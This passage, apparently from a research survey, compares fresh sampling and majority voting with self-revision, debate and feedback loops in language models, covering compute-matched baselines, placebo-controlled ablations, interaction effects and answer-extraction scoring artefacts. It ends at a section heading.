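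More recently, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared SWE-agent, which writes, runs and debugs code in a terminal, with separate attempts of one model call each. The test used 216 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and allowed each method up to 2 dollars or 50 model calls per problem. The separate attempts solved more problems for the same money and number of calls. SWE-agent still solved fewer problems when the money was split among three shorter runs.

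For a single problem, Dong and Shigida prove that the best method to repeat under a large fixed budget is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and $c$ is its cost. Suppose an agent run costs 40 cents and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a single call costs 5 cents and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The values are 4.0 and 7.1 per dollar, so the single call is the better buy. For 40 cents, eight such calls have a 94 percent chance of at least one success.

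The formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts if $p$ is an average over problems of different difficulty. In the opening example, the average chance is 50 percent, so the formula predicts that two attempts would solve 75 percent of the problems, but they solve 66 percent. The Codeforces comparison also relies on the site's official judge to identify the correct program, and it covers only short, self-contained problems. Dong and Shigida therefore do not extend their conclusion to software engineering, where an agent has to navigate a large codebase.

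### When a vote picks the winner

Maths problems usually come without tests, so the natural baseline is self-consistency, a majority vote among fresh responses. Huang and colleagues compared it with debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated every GSM8K problem for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and scored 83.0 percent. Self-consistency with nine responses scored 88.2 percent.

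The paper that introduced the debate method compared it with a vote among three responses, one from each copy of the model. Debate seemed slightly better than this baseline, which scored 82.5 percent, but it used three times as many responses.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extended this comparison to seven methods, with a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency usually did better than debate and Reflexion. The answers in a debate became less varied with each round, which makes it more likely that all the copies of the model settle on the same mistake.

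Wang and colleagues also model when voting works. If each answer is simply right or wrong, more votes push accuracy on a question towards 100 percent when $p$ is above one half and towards zero when it is below. With many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with a much smaller share of the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more common.

One method, Tree of Thoughts, clearly beat voting. It builds partial solutions, has the model rate them and continues from the best ones. On the Game of 24, it beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4, even after accounting for the compute it used, but lost to voting with GPT-3.5. Partial solutions in this game are as easy to check as final ones, so a capable model can discard bad ones early.

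### What counts as the same budget?

These studies matched compute by counting programs, responses, calls, tokens or dollars, and the choice of measure can change the result. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), the most detailed comparison so far, shows how far these measures can diverge.

- **Calls** are easy to count, but a critique is often much shorter than a solution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a version of Reflexion made seven calls and generated 1,197 tokens. A fresh answer took 297 tokens. Matching calls would give the baseline seven answers, while matching generated tokens would give it four.
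- **Generated tokens** must include critiques, reflections and other text that never reaches the user. This measure doesn't count the text that a model reads.
- **All tokens** also include that text, which usually counts against revision because the model rereads its earlier work. Picking the best of eight solutions took 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per generated token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting.
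- **Money** is the input and output tokens multiplied by their prices. A provider may charge for a shared prompt only once when it generates several answers in parallel.
- **Time** favours fresh attempts when there is enough hardware to run them at once. Each revision has to wait for the previous one.

The right measure of compute depends on what limits the user. Someone waiting for an answer cares about time, and someone processing a million documents cares about money. Generated tokens are a reasonable default, but a method that wins only on this measure may lose its advantage once input tokens are also counted.

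### A whole curve from one pool of answers

Self-consistency can use any number of answers, so a fair comparison needs its accuracy at the exact cost of the method under test. Mirzaei estimates this without a separate run for each number of votes:

1. Generate 16 fresh answers to each question, recording the length of each.
2. Draw $N$ of the 16 at random, without repeats. Record whether their most common answer is right and how many tokens they took in total.
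3. Do this 200 times for each question, then average the accuracy and the cost.
4. Repeat for $N$ = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, and join the points.
5. Read off the accuracy at the average cost of the method under test.

Separate runs would need 52 answers per question instead of 16. Joining the points with straight lines slightly understates the baseline, because accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off.

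With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the curve rises from 70.1 percent at 297 tokens to 80.9 percent at 4,749. Self-Refine scored 72.0 percent using 1,784 tokens, which is 6.3 points below the curve's 78.3 percent at that token count.

### Seven methods against the curve

Mirzaei tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. None of the methods had access to the right answers. Three of them were a single chain of thought (one step-by-step answer), Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism, and debate. In Plan-and-Solve, the model writes a plan before answering. In Reflexion, it retries only if it judges its answer wrong, while in "Forced Reflexion" it always reflects and retries three times. In the last method, the model writes eight answers and chooses the best.

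The table gives each method's distance from the self-consistency curve in percentage points. Bold marks differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of methods tested on that model and benchmark.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
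| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | **−4.7** | −5.1 | **−3.6** | **−6.3** |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | **−9.0** | **−5.3** | −4.2 | **−5.5** | **−10.1** |
| Choosing from eight | **−7.7** | **−8.1** | −4.9 | **−14.1** | −2.6 | −2.4 |

None of the 36 comparisons was reliably above the curve, and ten were reliably below it. All ten involved a model criticising, rewriting or choosing among its own answers. With a stricter correction across all 36, two of the ten remained significant.

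Self-Refine can fall below the curve without making answers worse. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, it scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought, so its revisions either fixed as many answers as they broke or did neither. The shortfall is the accuracy the model would have gained by using the extra tokens for fresh attempts.

The study could usually detect only differences of about five or six points or more, so it may have missed smaller benefits. Its limit of 1,024 tokens per call also helped voting, because a vote can succeed even if some answers are cut off, while a method that produces a single answer fails if that answer is cut off. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished with the 7-billion-parameter model, choosing from eight moved from 2.4 points below the curve to 2.7 above it, and Self-Refine's shortfall shrank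 from 6.3 to 4.5 points. The excluded questions tended to be harder, so neither set of questions clearly gives the right comparison.

Ordinary Reflexion scored well and used little compute with the smallest model, but those scores came from a single chain of thought. The model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or retried. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped after its first answer on 77 percent of the GSM8K questions and 31 percent of the MATH-500 ones. Any test of a method that decides when to act should report how often it acted.

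### Counting answers or choosing one

Comparing different procedures leaves some doubt about which difference matters. Mirzaei removed most of that doubt by testing two ways of selecting from the same eight answers, which came from the last method in the table. In one, the model chose an answer, and in the other, a program returned the most common one.

| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Most common answer | Difference |
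|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting was significantly better with the two smaller models, but not with the largest. The smallest model picked the first answer in the list about three quarters of the time, so part of its problem was favoring the first position.

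The gap mostly closed because the largest model's choice usually matched the vote. On GSM8K, the two differed on 30 of 150 questions with the smallest model and 8 with the largest. In every setting, when exactly one of the two was right, it was the vote at least two-thirds of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the results imply only five such questions on GSM8K and six on MATH-500, so they are weak evidence of how well larger models would choose. Mirzaei also tested only one short prompt for choosing, and a model trained to check answers might do better.

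### Reasoning models

Larger reasoning models also tend to gain more from fresh attempts than from revision. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On competition maths and programming, several fresh solutions generally did better than the same number of solutions written one after another. They tested three explanations:

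- **Selection.** A vote or a test selects among the fresh solutions, while a chain of revisions normally returns the last one. Applying the same selection to the chain narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it.
- **Longer input.** A revising model has to read its earlier solutions. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash had to read 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming problem, its accuracy hardly changed (63.2 percent, compared with 62.2 without the code).
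- **Less exploration.** Models thought for less time once they had seen an earlier solution, and their new solutions were more alike. On one competition problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used nearly the same argument and both gave 147. The right answer was 735.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the lack of exploration matters most. The shorter thinking also means revision probably used fewer generated tokens, so comparing equal numbers of solutions favours fresh attempts. On maths, asking the model to re-answer worked better than asking it to find problems and improve its answer, but on programming the two requests worked about equally well.

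Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite. They tested five open models with at least 20 billion parameters, giving each the same number of tokens for fresh attempts as for successive refinements. Refinement did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B solved 23 of the 30 problems with six successive attempts and 9 with a vote among six fresh ones.

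The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may explain part of refinement's advantage, because a refinement can continue from unfinished work, whereas a fresh attempt that hits the limit is lost. Consistent with this, Qwen3-235B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3 to 40.0 percent when the number of fresh attempts rose from three to nine, and the gaps were mostly smaller on GPQA's science questions. In Mirzaei's study, a length limit helped voting instead, so such limits can favour either side. Repeating the test with a limit that few answers reach would show how much of the advantage comes from correction.

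### Dividing the budget between revising and starting again

A system can also combine revision with fresh attempts. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) starts with four solutions and has the model revise each one at temperature zero, using the same prompt each time. If a revision reproduces its input exactly, the next one would too, so the method keeps that answer as a vote and starts a fresh solution in its place. At the end, it returns the most common answer. The method does not need to judge whether a solution is right, and a solution that has stopped changing may well be wrong.

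Bilal and colleagues matched budgets by counting arithmetic operations, including those used to read text. With a 7-billion-parameter maths model, the method tied with ordinary voting on three of five competition benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Most of the improvement over the first four solutions came from fresh solutions, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points, while revising the first four added at most 2.5.

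The balance between repaired and damaged answers predicted whether revision would do better than voting. For each combination of model and benchmark, Bilal and colleagues subtracted the number of damaged answers from the number of repaired ones and divided by the number of revisions. Their method beat voting by 1.3 points on average when the result was above 0.25 percent, but lost by 8.7 points when it was negative. A developer could measure this balance on a few hundred problems with known answers before deciding how to use a larger compute budget.

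Two of the method's biggest wins, of 7.0 and 14.5 points with a Gemma 4 model, came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The model put its final answer in the required box in only 37 to 41 percent of its first solutions, compared with 98 to 100 percent after revision.

The comparison between revising and voting also depends on whether the budget limits total computation or the number of consecutive steps. With the same amount of computation on a sample of MATH-500 problems, the combined method and voting were equally accurate, but the combined method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question and voting took 176.5. With a limit on consecutive steps, they were again equally accurate, but voting needed less than half the computation. Voting was slow in the first case because it ran in four parallel slots and had to generate many answers in each. With more hardware, it could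 have generated them all at once.

### Where fresh attempts are a poor substitute

Voting isn't an option for essays because it needs answers that a program can count. Mirzaei points out that the alternative to revising an essay may be picking a draft at random, which revision could easily beat. Self-Refine's large gains were mostly on tasks of this kind, and results on maths problems do not contradict them.

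Each fresh attempt also has to begin from the original state, which an agent can't return to once its actions have had lasting effects. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) notes that company workspaces and cloud services are often shared, persistent and too costly to copy, and that parallel runs can interfere with each other. It proposes using a model to predict the results of actions, so that an agent can explore several routes without carrying them all out.

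Even when agents can restart, someone has to choose between the finished runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. More runs raised the chance that at least one succeeded, but the agents could not reliably tell which one had. Longer single runs were not a dependable alternative, because accuracy eventually levelled off or fell, and on some tasks it fell from the start.

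More votes also don't teach a model how to respond when someone disputes its answer. Abbasloo and Cheng gave Qwen3-8B the same first answers and the same opposing arguments from a Gemini model across nine benchmarks. The model ended with the right answer 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent using a vote among 64 samples, 52.7 percent with a prompt to reflect, and 66.4 percent with their method of training against self-generated objections.

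## How can an ablation show that the feedback itself did the work?

A procedure can beat fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute even if the content of its feedback didn't cause the gain. The usual check is to remove the feedback step and measure how far the score falls. *ARIA* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language whose compiler rejects badly formed statements. The agent, Aria, breaks a statement into the concepts it depends on, looks them up in Lean's library, defines any that are missing, and then writes the formal statement. It gets up to 16 attempts at each definition and at the final statement, and receives the compiler's error message after each failure.

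Deleting this loop cut Aria's accuracy from 44 to 14 percent on FATE-X, a set of hard algebra problems from PhD exams and research papers. Wang and colleagues conclude that reflection is crucial, but the deletion removed both the error messages and up to 15 further attempts at every step. Losing those attempts could explain the whole drop, even if the messages were useless.

Extra attempts help with this kind of translation. Wang and colleagues ran Goedel-V2, a specialised model, without giving it error messages. It produced a statement that compiled for 27 percent of the FATE-X problems with one attempt, 37 percent with 16 and 63 percent with 128.

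Without the loop, Aria also did worse than a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 21 percent. This is probably because Aria writes several pieces of code for one problem, and one bad piece can make the whole solution fail. If each of three pieces has a 60 percent chance of compiling on the first attempt, all three compile only 22 percent of the time. Part of the 30-point drop may therefore come from removing retries from a system designed to rely on them.

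### Replacing the feedback instead of deleting it

A better ablation keeps the extra attempts and changes only the feedback. Suppose a model writes a program to find the median of a list, and the program returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The table gives five messages the model could receive before it tries again.

| Message | Example | What real feedback adds to it |
|---|---|---|
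| Generic retry | "Your program failed. Try again." | Content, length, layout and any extra call that wrote the feedback |
| Blank message | The usual feedback form with nothing under "failed tests" | Content, and the presence of any text at all |
| Shuffled feedback | A failed test from a program that sorts names | A match between the feedback and the program |
| Form-matched placebo | A bullet point saying that the program must handle all valid inputs | Information about what this program got wrong |
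| Real feedback | A bullet point saying that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 should be 2.5 | – |

Comparing the controls with each other is also useful, because each adds something to the one before. In a generic retry, unlike a fresh attempt, the model sees its earlier program and learns that it failed. The blank message adds the layout of the feedback. If a critic normally writes the feedback, the experimenter can give the critic blank evidence so the extra call still happens. The placebo adds text to the blank layout.

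The model must receive every type of message on the same occasions. If real feedback arrives only after a failure, a placebo that arrives after every attempt is a poor control, because the arrival of real feedback also signals that the answer is wrong.

### How shuffled feedback can exaggerate a benefit

Shuffled feedback is an imperfect control. It has the vocabulary and detail of real feedback, but it can also mislead the model, as an experiment in *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) shows. REFLEX writes programs that control simulated machines. A critic looks at an image of how a program behaved and describes what went wrong. An actor, which never sees the image, then rewrites the program.

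Wang tested the critic on Acrobot, a task where the goal is to swing a two-part pendulum upward. The critic received the right image, a blank one, or one from a different program. Another version had no critic and used the saved calls for more rewrites. All ten runs of each version reached the target score.

| What the critic saw | Average number of model calls to reach the target |
|---|---|
| The right image | 5.5 |
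| A blank image | 9.5 |
| Nothing (no critic) | 10.3 |
| Another program's image | 14.7 |

Comparing only the right and the shuffled images would suggest that good evidence saves 9.2 calls. The blank image shows that this figure has two parts:

$$\underbrace{14.7 - 5.5}_{9.2} = \underbrace{(9.5 - 5.5)}_{4.0\text{: help from the right image}} + \underbrace{(14.7 - 9.5)}_{5.2\text{: harm from the wrong one}}$$

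More than half of the difference comes from the harm done by giving the critic the wrong image. The critic then probably describes faults that the program doesn't have, and the actor wastes calls trying to fix them.

The averages are rough, with standard errors of 1.6 to 4.4 calls. Wang found stronger evidence by tracking the quality of the best program throughout each run. By that measure, the right image did significantly better than all three alternatives. It made the search faster but hardly changed the final scores. In a separate Acrobot test with a limit of 20 calls, REFLEX reached the target in 6 of 10 runs both with and without the critic. That fits poorly with an average of 5.5 calls, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

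Shuffled feedback can also make real feedback look less useful than it is. Advice written for another program, such as a reminder to handle empty lists, may also help with this one. An experimenter who uses shuffled feedback therefore needs a neutral control as well, to tell whether the shuffled messages helped, hurt or had no effect.

### Real test results against placebo bullets

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran the most complete experiment of this kind, using three programming models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model first wrote eight programs for each task from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. İşcan selected 290 model-task pairs in which all eight programs had failed the public tests. For each pair, the model then made four more attempts under each of five conditions. A pair counted as solved under a condition if at least one of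 the four programs passed both the public tests and further tests that never appeared in a prompt.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Up to six tests that the program failed | 15 |
| The failed program and the failed tests | 26 |
| The failed program and placebo bullets | 11 |

The placebo bullets were general statements about what a program should do, and a script checked that they contained no function names or test values. In every round, İşcan copied the program from the condition with real test results into the placebo condition and used the same number of bullets. The two prompts therefore had the same code, instruction and layout.

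To compare two conditions, İşcan counted the discordant pairs, which are the cases that exactly one of them solved.

| Comparison | Only the first solved it | Only the second solved it | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and test results, against program and placebo | 22 | 7 | +15 |
| Program and test results, against program alone | 21 | 3 | +18 |
| Program and placebo, against program alone | 11 | 8 | +3 |
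| Fresh attempts, against program alone | 25 | 7 | +18 |
| Program and test results, against fresh attempts | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If real and placebo bullets were equally useful, each of their 29 discordant pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance that the real test results would win at least 22 of them is

$$\sum_{k=22}^{29} \binom{29}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{29} = 0.004$$

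This is good evidence that the content of the test results helped. Results with the placebo differed little from those with the program alone, so there is no sign that the placebo did harm, and it is unlikely to have exaggerated the benefit as Wang's shuffled images did.

However, the test results mostly made up for the harm of showing the models their failed program. The models solved 26 cases when they started again from the task and 8 when they saw the failed program without test results. A study that used the program alone as its baseline would have reported that feedback more than tripled the number of solved cases. A user could have got the same improvement with much shorter prompts by discarding the failed program and starting again.

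The prompts that included a program ended with an instruction to write a corrected, different solution, and that instruction might have caused the harm. İşcan tested this by adding the instruction to the task without showing the program. The models solved 23 cases, close to the 26 for fresh attempts. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the failed program or the length it adds. One possible explanation is anchoring, in which the model stays too close to its earlier solution, but the experiment did not test that directly.

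There are two reasons for caution about the 15-case advantage over the placebo. First, when İşcan repeated the comparison on 60 other cases, three discordant pairs favored the placebo and one favored the real test results. Four pairs are too few to overturn the main result, but they don't support it either. Second, relevance wasn't the only difference between the placebo and the real results. The two prompts were almost equally long on average, but the real results contained numbers and code snippets, while the placebo was ordinary prose. Failed tests from other tasks would have been a useful further control, because they look exactly like the real ones.

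### Why a tie does not prove equivalence

Fresh attempts and code with test results each solved 26 cases, but they had only 6 in common, so the equal totals could be a coincidence.

İşcan estimated the difference between the two success rates as zero, with a 95 percent interval from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with either method having a real advantage of up to about 13 cases, which is half of what each one solved.

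To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. With a margin of 2 points, the interval here would have to be less than half as wide. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so İşcan would have needed about 1,400 cases instead of 290. Testing only whether one method is better can't show equivalence, because a small study will often find no significant difference even when there is one.

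An overall tie can also hide opposite effects. İşcan split the cases by the share of public tests that the best earlier program had passed. Among the 159 cases where it had passed none, attempts given code with test results solved 8 fewer than fresh attempts did. Among the 109 where it had passed at least a third, they solved 10 more. This pattern is plausible, since a nearly correct program is more worth repairing. But İşcan chose the split after seeing the data, and later experiments on the near misses gave the pattern little support. In those experiments, the two most promising kinds of feedback, the model's own nearly correct code and a record of what the code did when it ran, only tied with their placebos.

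The result also depends on where the experiment stopped. After two of the four attempts, the model had solved 17 cases when given code with test results and 8 with fresh attempts. Some of that lead was luck, since fresh attempts solved 4, 4, 7 and 11 new cases in the four rounds, although the prompt was the same each time and nothing should have improved the later rounds. Still, a user limited to two attempts might do better with the feedback.

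### Beating the baseline, then the placebo

A second study, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), made the comparison with a placebo part of a rule fixed in advance. A method must solve a set number more tasks than a baseline to pass the "signal gate", and must also beat every placebo by a set number to pass the "content gate". If a method passes only the signal gate, İşcan attributes its gain to the form of the feedback, although a method that benefits slightly from the content could also miss the content gate by chance.

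The study used 40 tasks that were hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with four attempts per task in each condition. In the first experiment, a program used the kinds of error that had occurred to choose among six kinds of repair prompt. To pass the content gate, it had to solve at least five more tasks than each of two controls: a placebo with the same layout but no error information, and a version with errors from other tasks. It failed because it solved 10 tasks, while the placebo without error information solved 12.

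The second experiment applied the same idea to training. İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model, on 1,964 examples that paired a task and a failed program with a description of the error. İşcan also trained a placebo adapter on the same examples, but with the descriptions shuffled so that none belonged to its task. The placebo was needed because training on any examples of this kind could improve a model, for instance by making it more used to the format. The model solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo adapter. The real adapter therefore failed at the signal gate, since it produced no gain that the content of the descriptions could explain.

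These null results are weak evidence against small effects, and a lead of two tasks doesn't show that the placebos were better. A win on five tasks with no losses would have passed the content gate, but chance alone would produce it about 3 percent of the time, which is above the 1.7 percent limit that İşcan's correction for three comparisons sets for the strongest one. All these counts come from public tests, because İşcan planned to run the hidden tests only if a method passed both gates.

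A placebo can easily become unfair, as a mistake in İşcan's pilot shows. The first placebo prompt removed the task description along with the error information and asked for a function with a made-up name, so almost any feedback would have beaten it. İşcan found the problem before the main experiment and restored the task description.

### Controls that change something else

A generic retry can also differ from the method under test in more than the feedback. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* trains a model by having it attempt each task, receive feedback, write a reflection and try again. Training rewards both attempts and the reflection. It also teaches the model to produce successful second attempts directly, so the model needs no reflection after training.

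In its ablation, *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reflection with a record of the first attempt and a general instruction to do better. The table gives the average reward after training, where 1 is the maximum. FrozenLake and Sokoban are grid puzzles whose rules the model had to work out.

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Generic retry | Written reflection |
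|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Written reflection did best in every row. But with Qwen3 on Sokoban, the gain over ordinary training was 0.81 with written reflection and 0.53 with the generic retry, so about two thirds of the gain was achieved without a written reflection.

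With Qwen3 on FrozenLake, the full method with reflection scored 0.34 higher than the generic retry control, but only 0.08 higher than ordinary training. The control did much worse than ordinary training, so it may itself have hurt performance. It shows the model its whole first attempt, and İşcan's small models did badly when they saw their own failures. In the full method, the model sees only the task and the reflection when it makes its second attempt. The control therefore both removes the reflection and adds the first attempt. Shi and colleagues could separate these two changes by adding a version that shows the model both the first attempt and the reflection.

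Sometimes an added reflection step changes nothing because the agent already has better feedback. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested such a step on 110 engineering tasks in OpenFOAM, a program that simulates fluid flow. Their agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a general coding tool. In one version, the prompt told the agent to reflect on its files before it ran a simulation. The agent completed 106 tasks (96.4 percent) with this instruction and 106 without it.

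Both versions received the simulator's output and could correct their work afterwards. The comparison therefore tests what a scripted reflection adds to real feedback, not the effect of removing that feedback. Shi and Zhang suggest that the model already checks its files without being told to. That is plausible, but with only four failures left, the instruction could have raised the score by at most 3.6 points. We also can't tell from the equal totals whether the two versions failed on the same tasks.

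Shi and Zhang credit repair after execution feedback with a much larger gain. The agent completed 71.8 percent of the tasks when it could run OpenFOAM's tools twice and 96.4 percent when it could run them ten times. This comparison has the same weakness as Aria's, because the larger limit allows more attempts as well as more feedback. Some of the harder tasks need more than two tool runs even when nothing goes wrong, so part of the gain may not come from repair.

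### Parts that depend on each other

Most ablation tables remove one component at a time from the full system. Readers often treat each drop in performance as that component's share of the gain, which is valid only if the components act independently.

Take a system with two parts, A and B. Write $S_{AB}$ for its score with both, $S_A$ and $S_B$ for its score with one, and $S_0$ for its score with neither. Removing A costs $S_{AB} - S_B$, and removing B costs $S_{AB} - S_A$. The sum of these drops differs from the whole gain, $S_{AB} - S_0$, by

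$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0$$

This quantity is the interaction. If the parts depend on each other, it is positive and the drops add up to more than the gain. If one part can replace the other, it is negative and the drops add up to less than the gain.

In the Reflexion ablation by Shinn and colleagues, the agent solved 4 fewer of the 50 problems without reflection and 8 fewer without the tests. These drops add up to 12, but using both components solved only 4 more problems than using neither, so the interaction is 8. This estimate is rough, and we can calculate it only because Shinn and colleagues tested all four combinations.

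Dong and colleagues removed one part at a time from Agent-Reflex, a method that trains Qwen3-8B to recover from tool errors and respond to user corrections. They did not test all the combinations. They ran each version on AgentNoiseBench, which adds faulty tool responses and confusing user behaviour to two existing benchmarks. The table shows the scores, with the drop from the full method in brackets.

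| Version | Based on τ²-Bench | Based on VitaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| Full method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without examples of repairing an error midway | 41.3 (−4.6) | 8.9 (−3.4) |
| Without examples of starting again with a better plan | 42.4 (−3.5) | 10.2 (−2.1) |
| Without examples of responding to a user's correction | 43.0 (−2.9) | 10.9 (−1.4) |
| Without token-by-token guidance from written recovery skills | 43.7 (−2.2) | 9.5 (−2.8) |

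On the VitaBench tasks, the four drops add up to 9.7 points, more than the 7.9 points the whole method gained, so they can't be separate shares of the gain. On the τ²-Bench tasks, the drops add up to 13.2 of the 25.7 points gained. The rest could come from parts that Dong and colleagues left in place, such as reinforcement learning with faulty tools, or from parts that can replace each other.

Removing any of the parts lowers the score, and Dong and colleagues conclude from this that the parts complement one another. But each removal would also lower the score if the parts worked independently. The table gives no margins of error, so the order of the smaller drops may be due to chance.

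Aria's other ablations suggest that its library search and retry loop can replace each other on one set of problems but are both necessary on another. On FATE-X, removing the search of Lean's library lowered accuracy only from 44 to 43 percent. Wang and colleagues think the compiler made up for the loss, because its messages point out names that don't exist and the agent can then look for the right ones by trial and error. On a set of 14 mathematical conjectures, the full agent translated 6 correctly. It translated none without the library search, none without the retry loop, and 1 without the step that breaks a statement into concepts. These three drops add up to 17 conjectures, more than the 6 that the full agent translated correctly.

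Testing every combination of four parts takes 16 versions, which requires a lot of compute if each needs its own training run. Testing two parts takes only four versions, so researchers can start with the pair that would test their explanation. For Aria, they could combine real or placebo compiler messages with the library search on or off, keeping the limit of 16 attempts throughout. If the messages make up for a missing search, replacing them with placebos should lower accuracy much more when the search is off.

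## Can scoring alone produce an apparent gain?

Models usually write out their working, so a scoring program must first find the final answer in the text. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a program that looks, in order, for a number after "####", a number in a box, a number after "the answer is", and the last number in the response.

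Suppose a model working on the gift-bag problem hits its token limit just after writing "so she needs 12 bags". The program falls back on the last number, returns 12 and marks the answer wrong. When asked to review its work, the model writes a shorter response that ends with "#### 24". This counts as a repair, although the model might have reached 24 the first time with a few more tokens. A program without the last-number rule would find no answer in the first response and also mark it wrong.

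Failures like this are common, especially with small models. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a fixed token limit cut off 65 percent of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The scoring program could not read an answer in 5.4 percent of the largest model's responses and 12.4 percent of the smallest model's. On a harder version of MMLU, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates of 6.0 percent for Llama 3 70B and 47.4 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model. Number formats also cause errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program that treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it would read the German "1.000" (one thousand) as 1.

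A scoring fault creates an apparent gain only if it affects the first and second answers differently. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen and colleagues regraded 326 pairs of answers to MATH problems with software that recognises equivalent formulas. Their original program had wrongly rejected answers in 92 pairs, but had made the same mistake before and after revision, so regrading did not change the net gain.

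### Splitting the net gain into content and format

Chen and colleagues separate changes in the answer from changes in whether the program can read it. Four shares of all the questions matter:

- $C^+$: both answers are readable, and revision makes a wrong one right.
- $C^-$: both answers are readable, and revision makes a right one wrong.
- $F^+$: the first answer is unreadable, and the revised one is readable and right.
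- $F^-$: the first answer is readable and right, and the revised one is unreadable.

Unreadable answers count as wrong, and no other case changes the score, so

$$\text{net gain} = \underbrace{(C^+ - C^-)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{F^+}_{\text{format recovery}} - \underbrace{F^-}_{\text{format loss}}$$

The table applies this to 100 invented questions.

| First answer | Revised answer | Questions | Change in score |
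|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, wrong | Readable, right | 3 | +3 |
| Readable, right | Readable, wrong | 4 | −4 |
| Unreadable | Readable, right | 11 | +11 |
| Readable, right | Unreadable | 2 | −2 |
| Readable, right | Readable, right | 50 | 0 |
| Readable, wrong | Readable, wrong | 23 | 0 |
| Other cases with an unreadable answer | | 7 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 56 to 64 percent, but the gain comes from format. Where the program could read both answers, revision fixed 3 answers and broke 4, a net loss of 1 point. Format changes added 11 points and removed 2. The unreadable answers also inflate the repair rate, which is 14 out of 44 (32 percent) over all the questions but 3 out of 26 (12 percent) where both answers are readable.

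The content part may differ from the effect of revision on reasoning, because nobody knows what the unreadable answers would have been. In some of the 11 recovered cases, the model may have been heading for a wrong answer that revision then corrected. Chen and colleagues' method puts the true effect in this example between −3 and +10 points. Even that range is too narrow, since revision may also have spoiled a right answer that the program could not read.

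### The same models with different prompts

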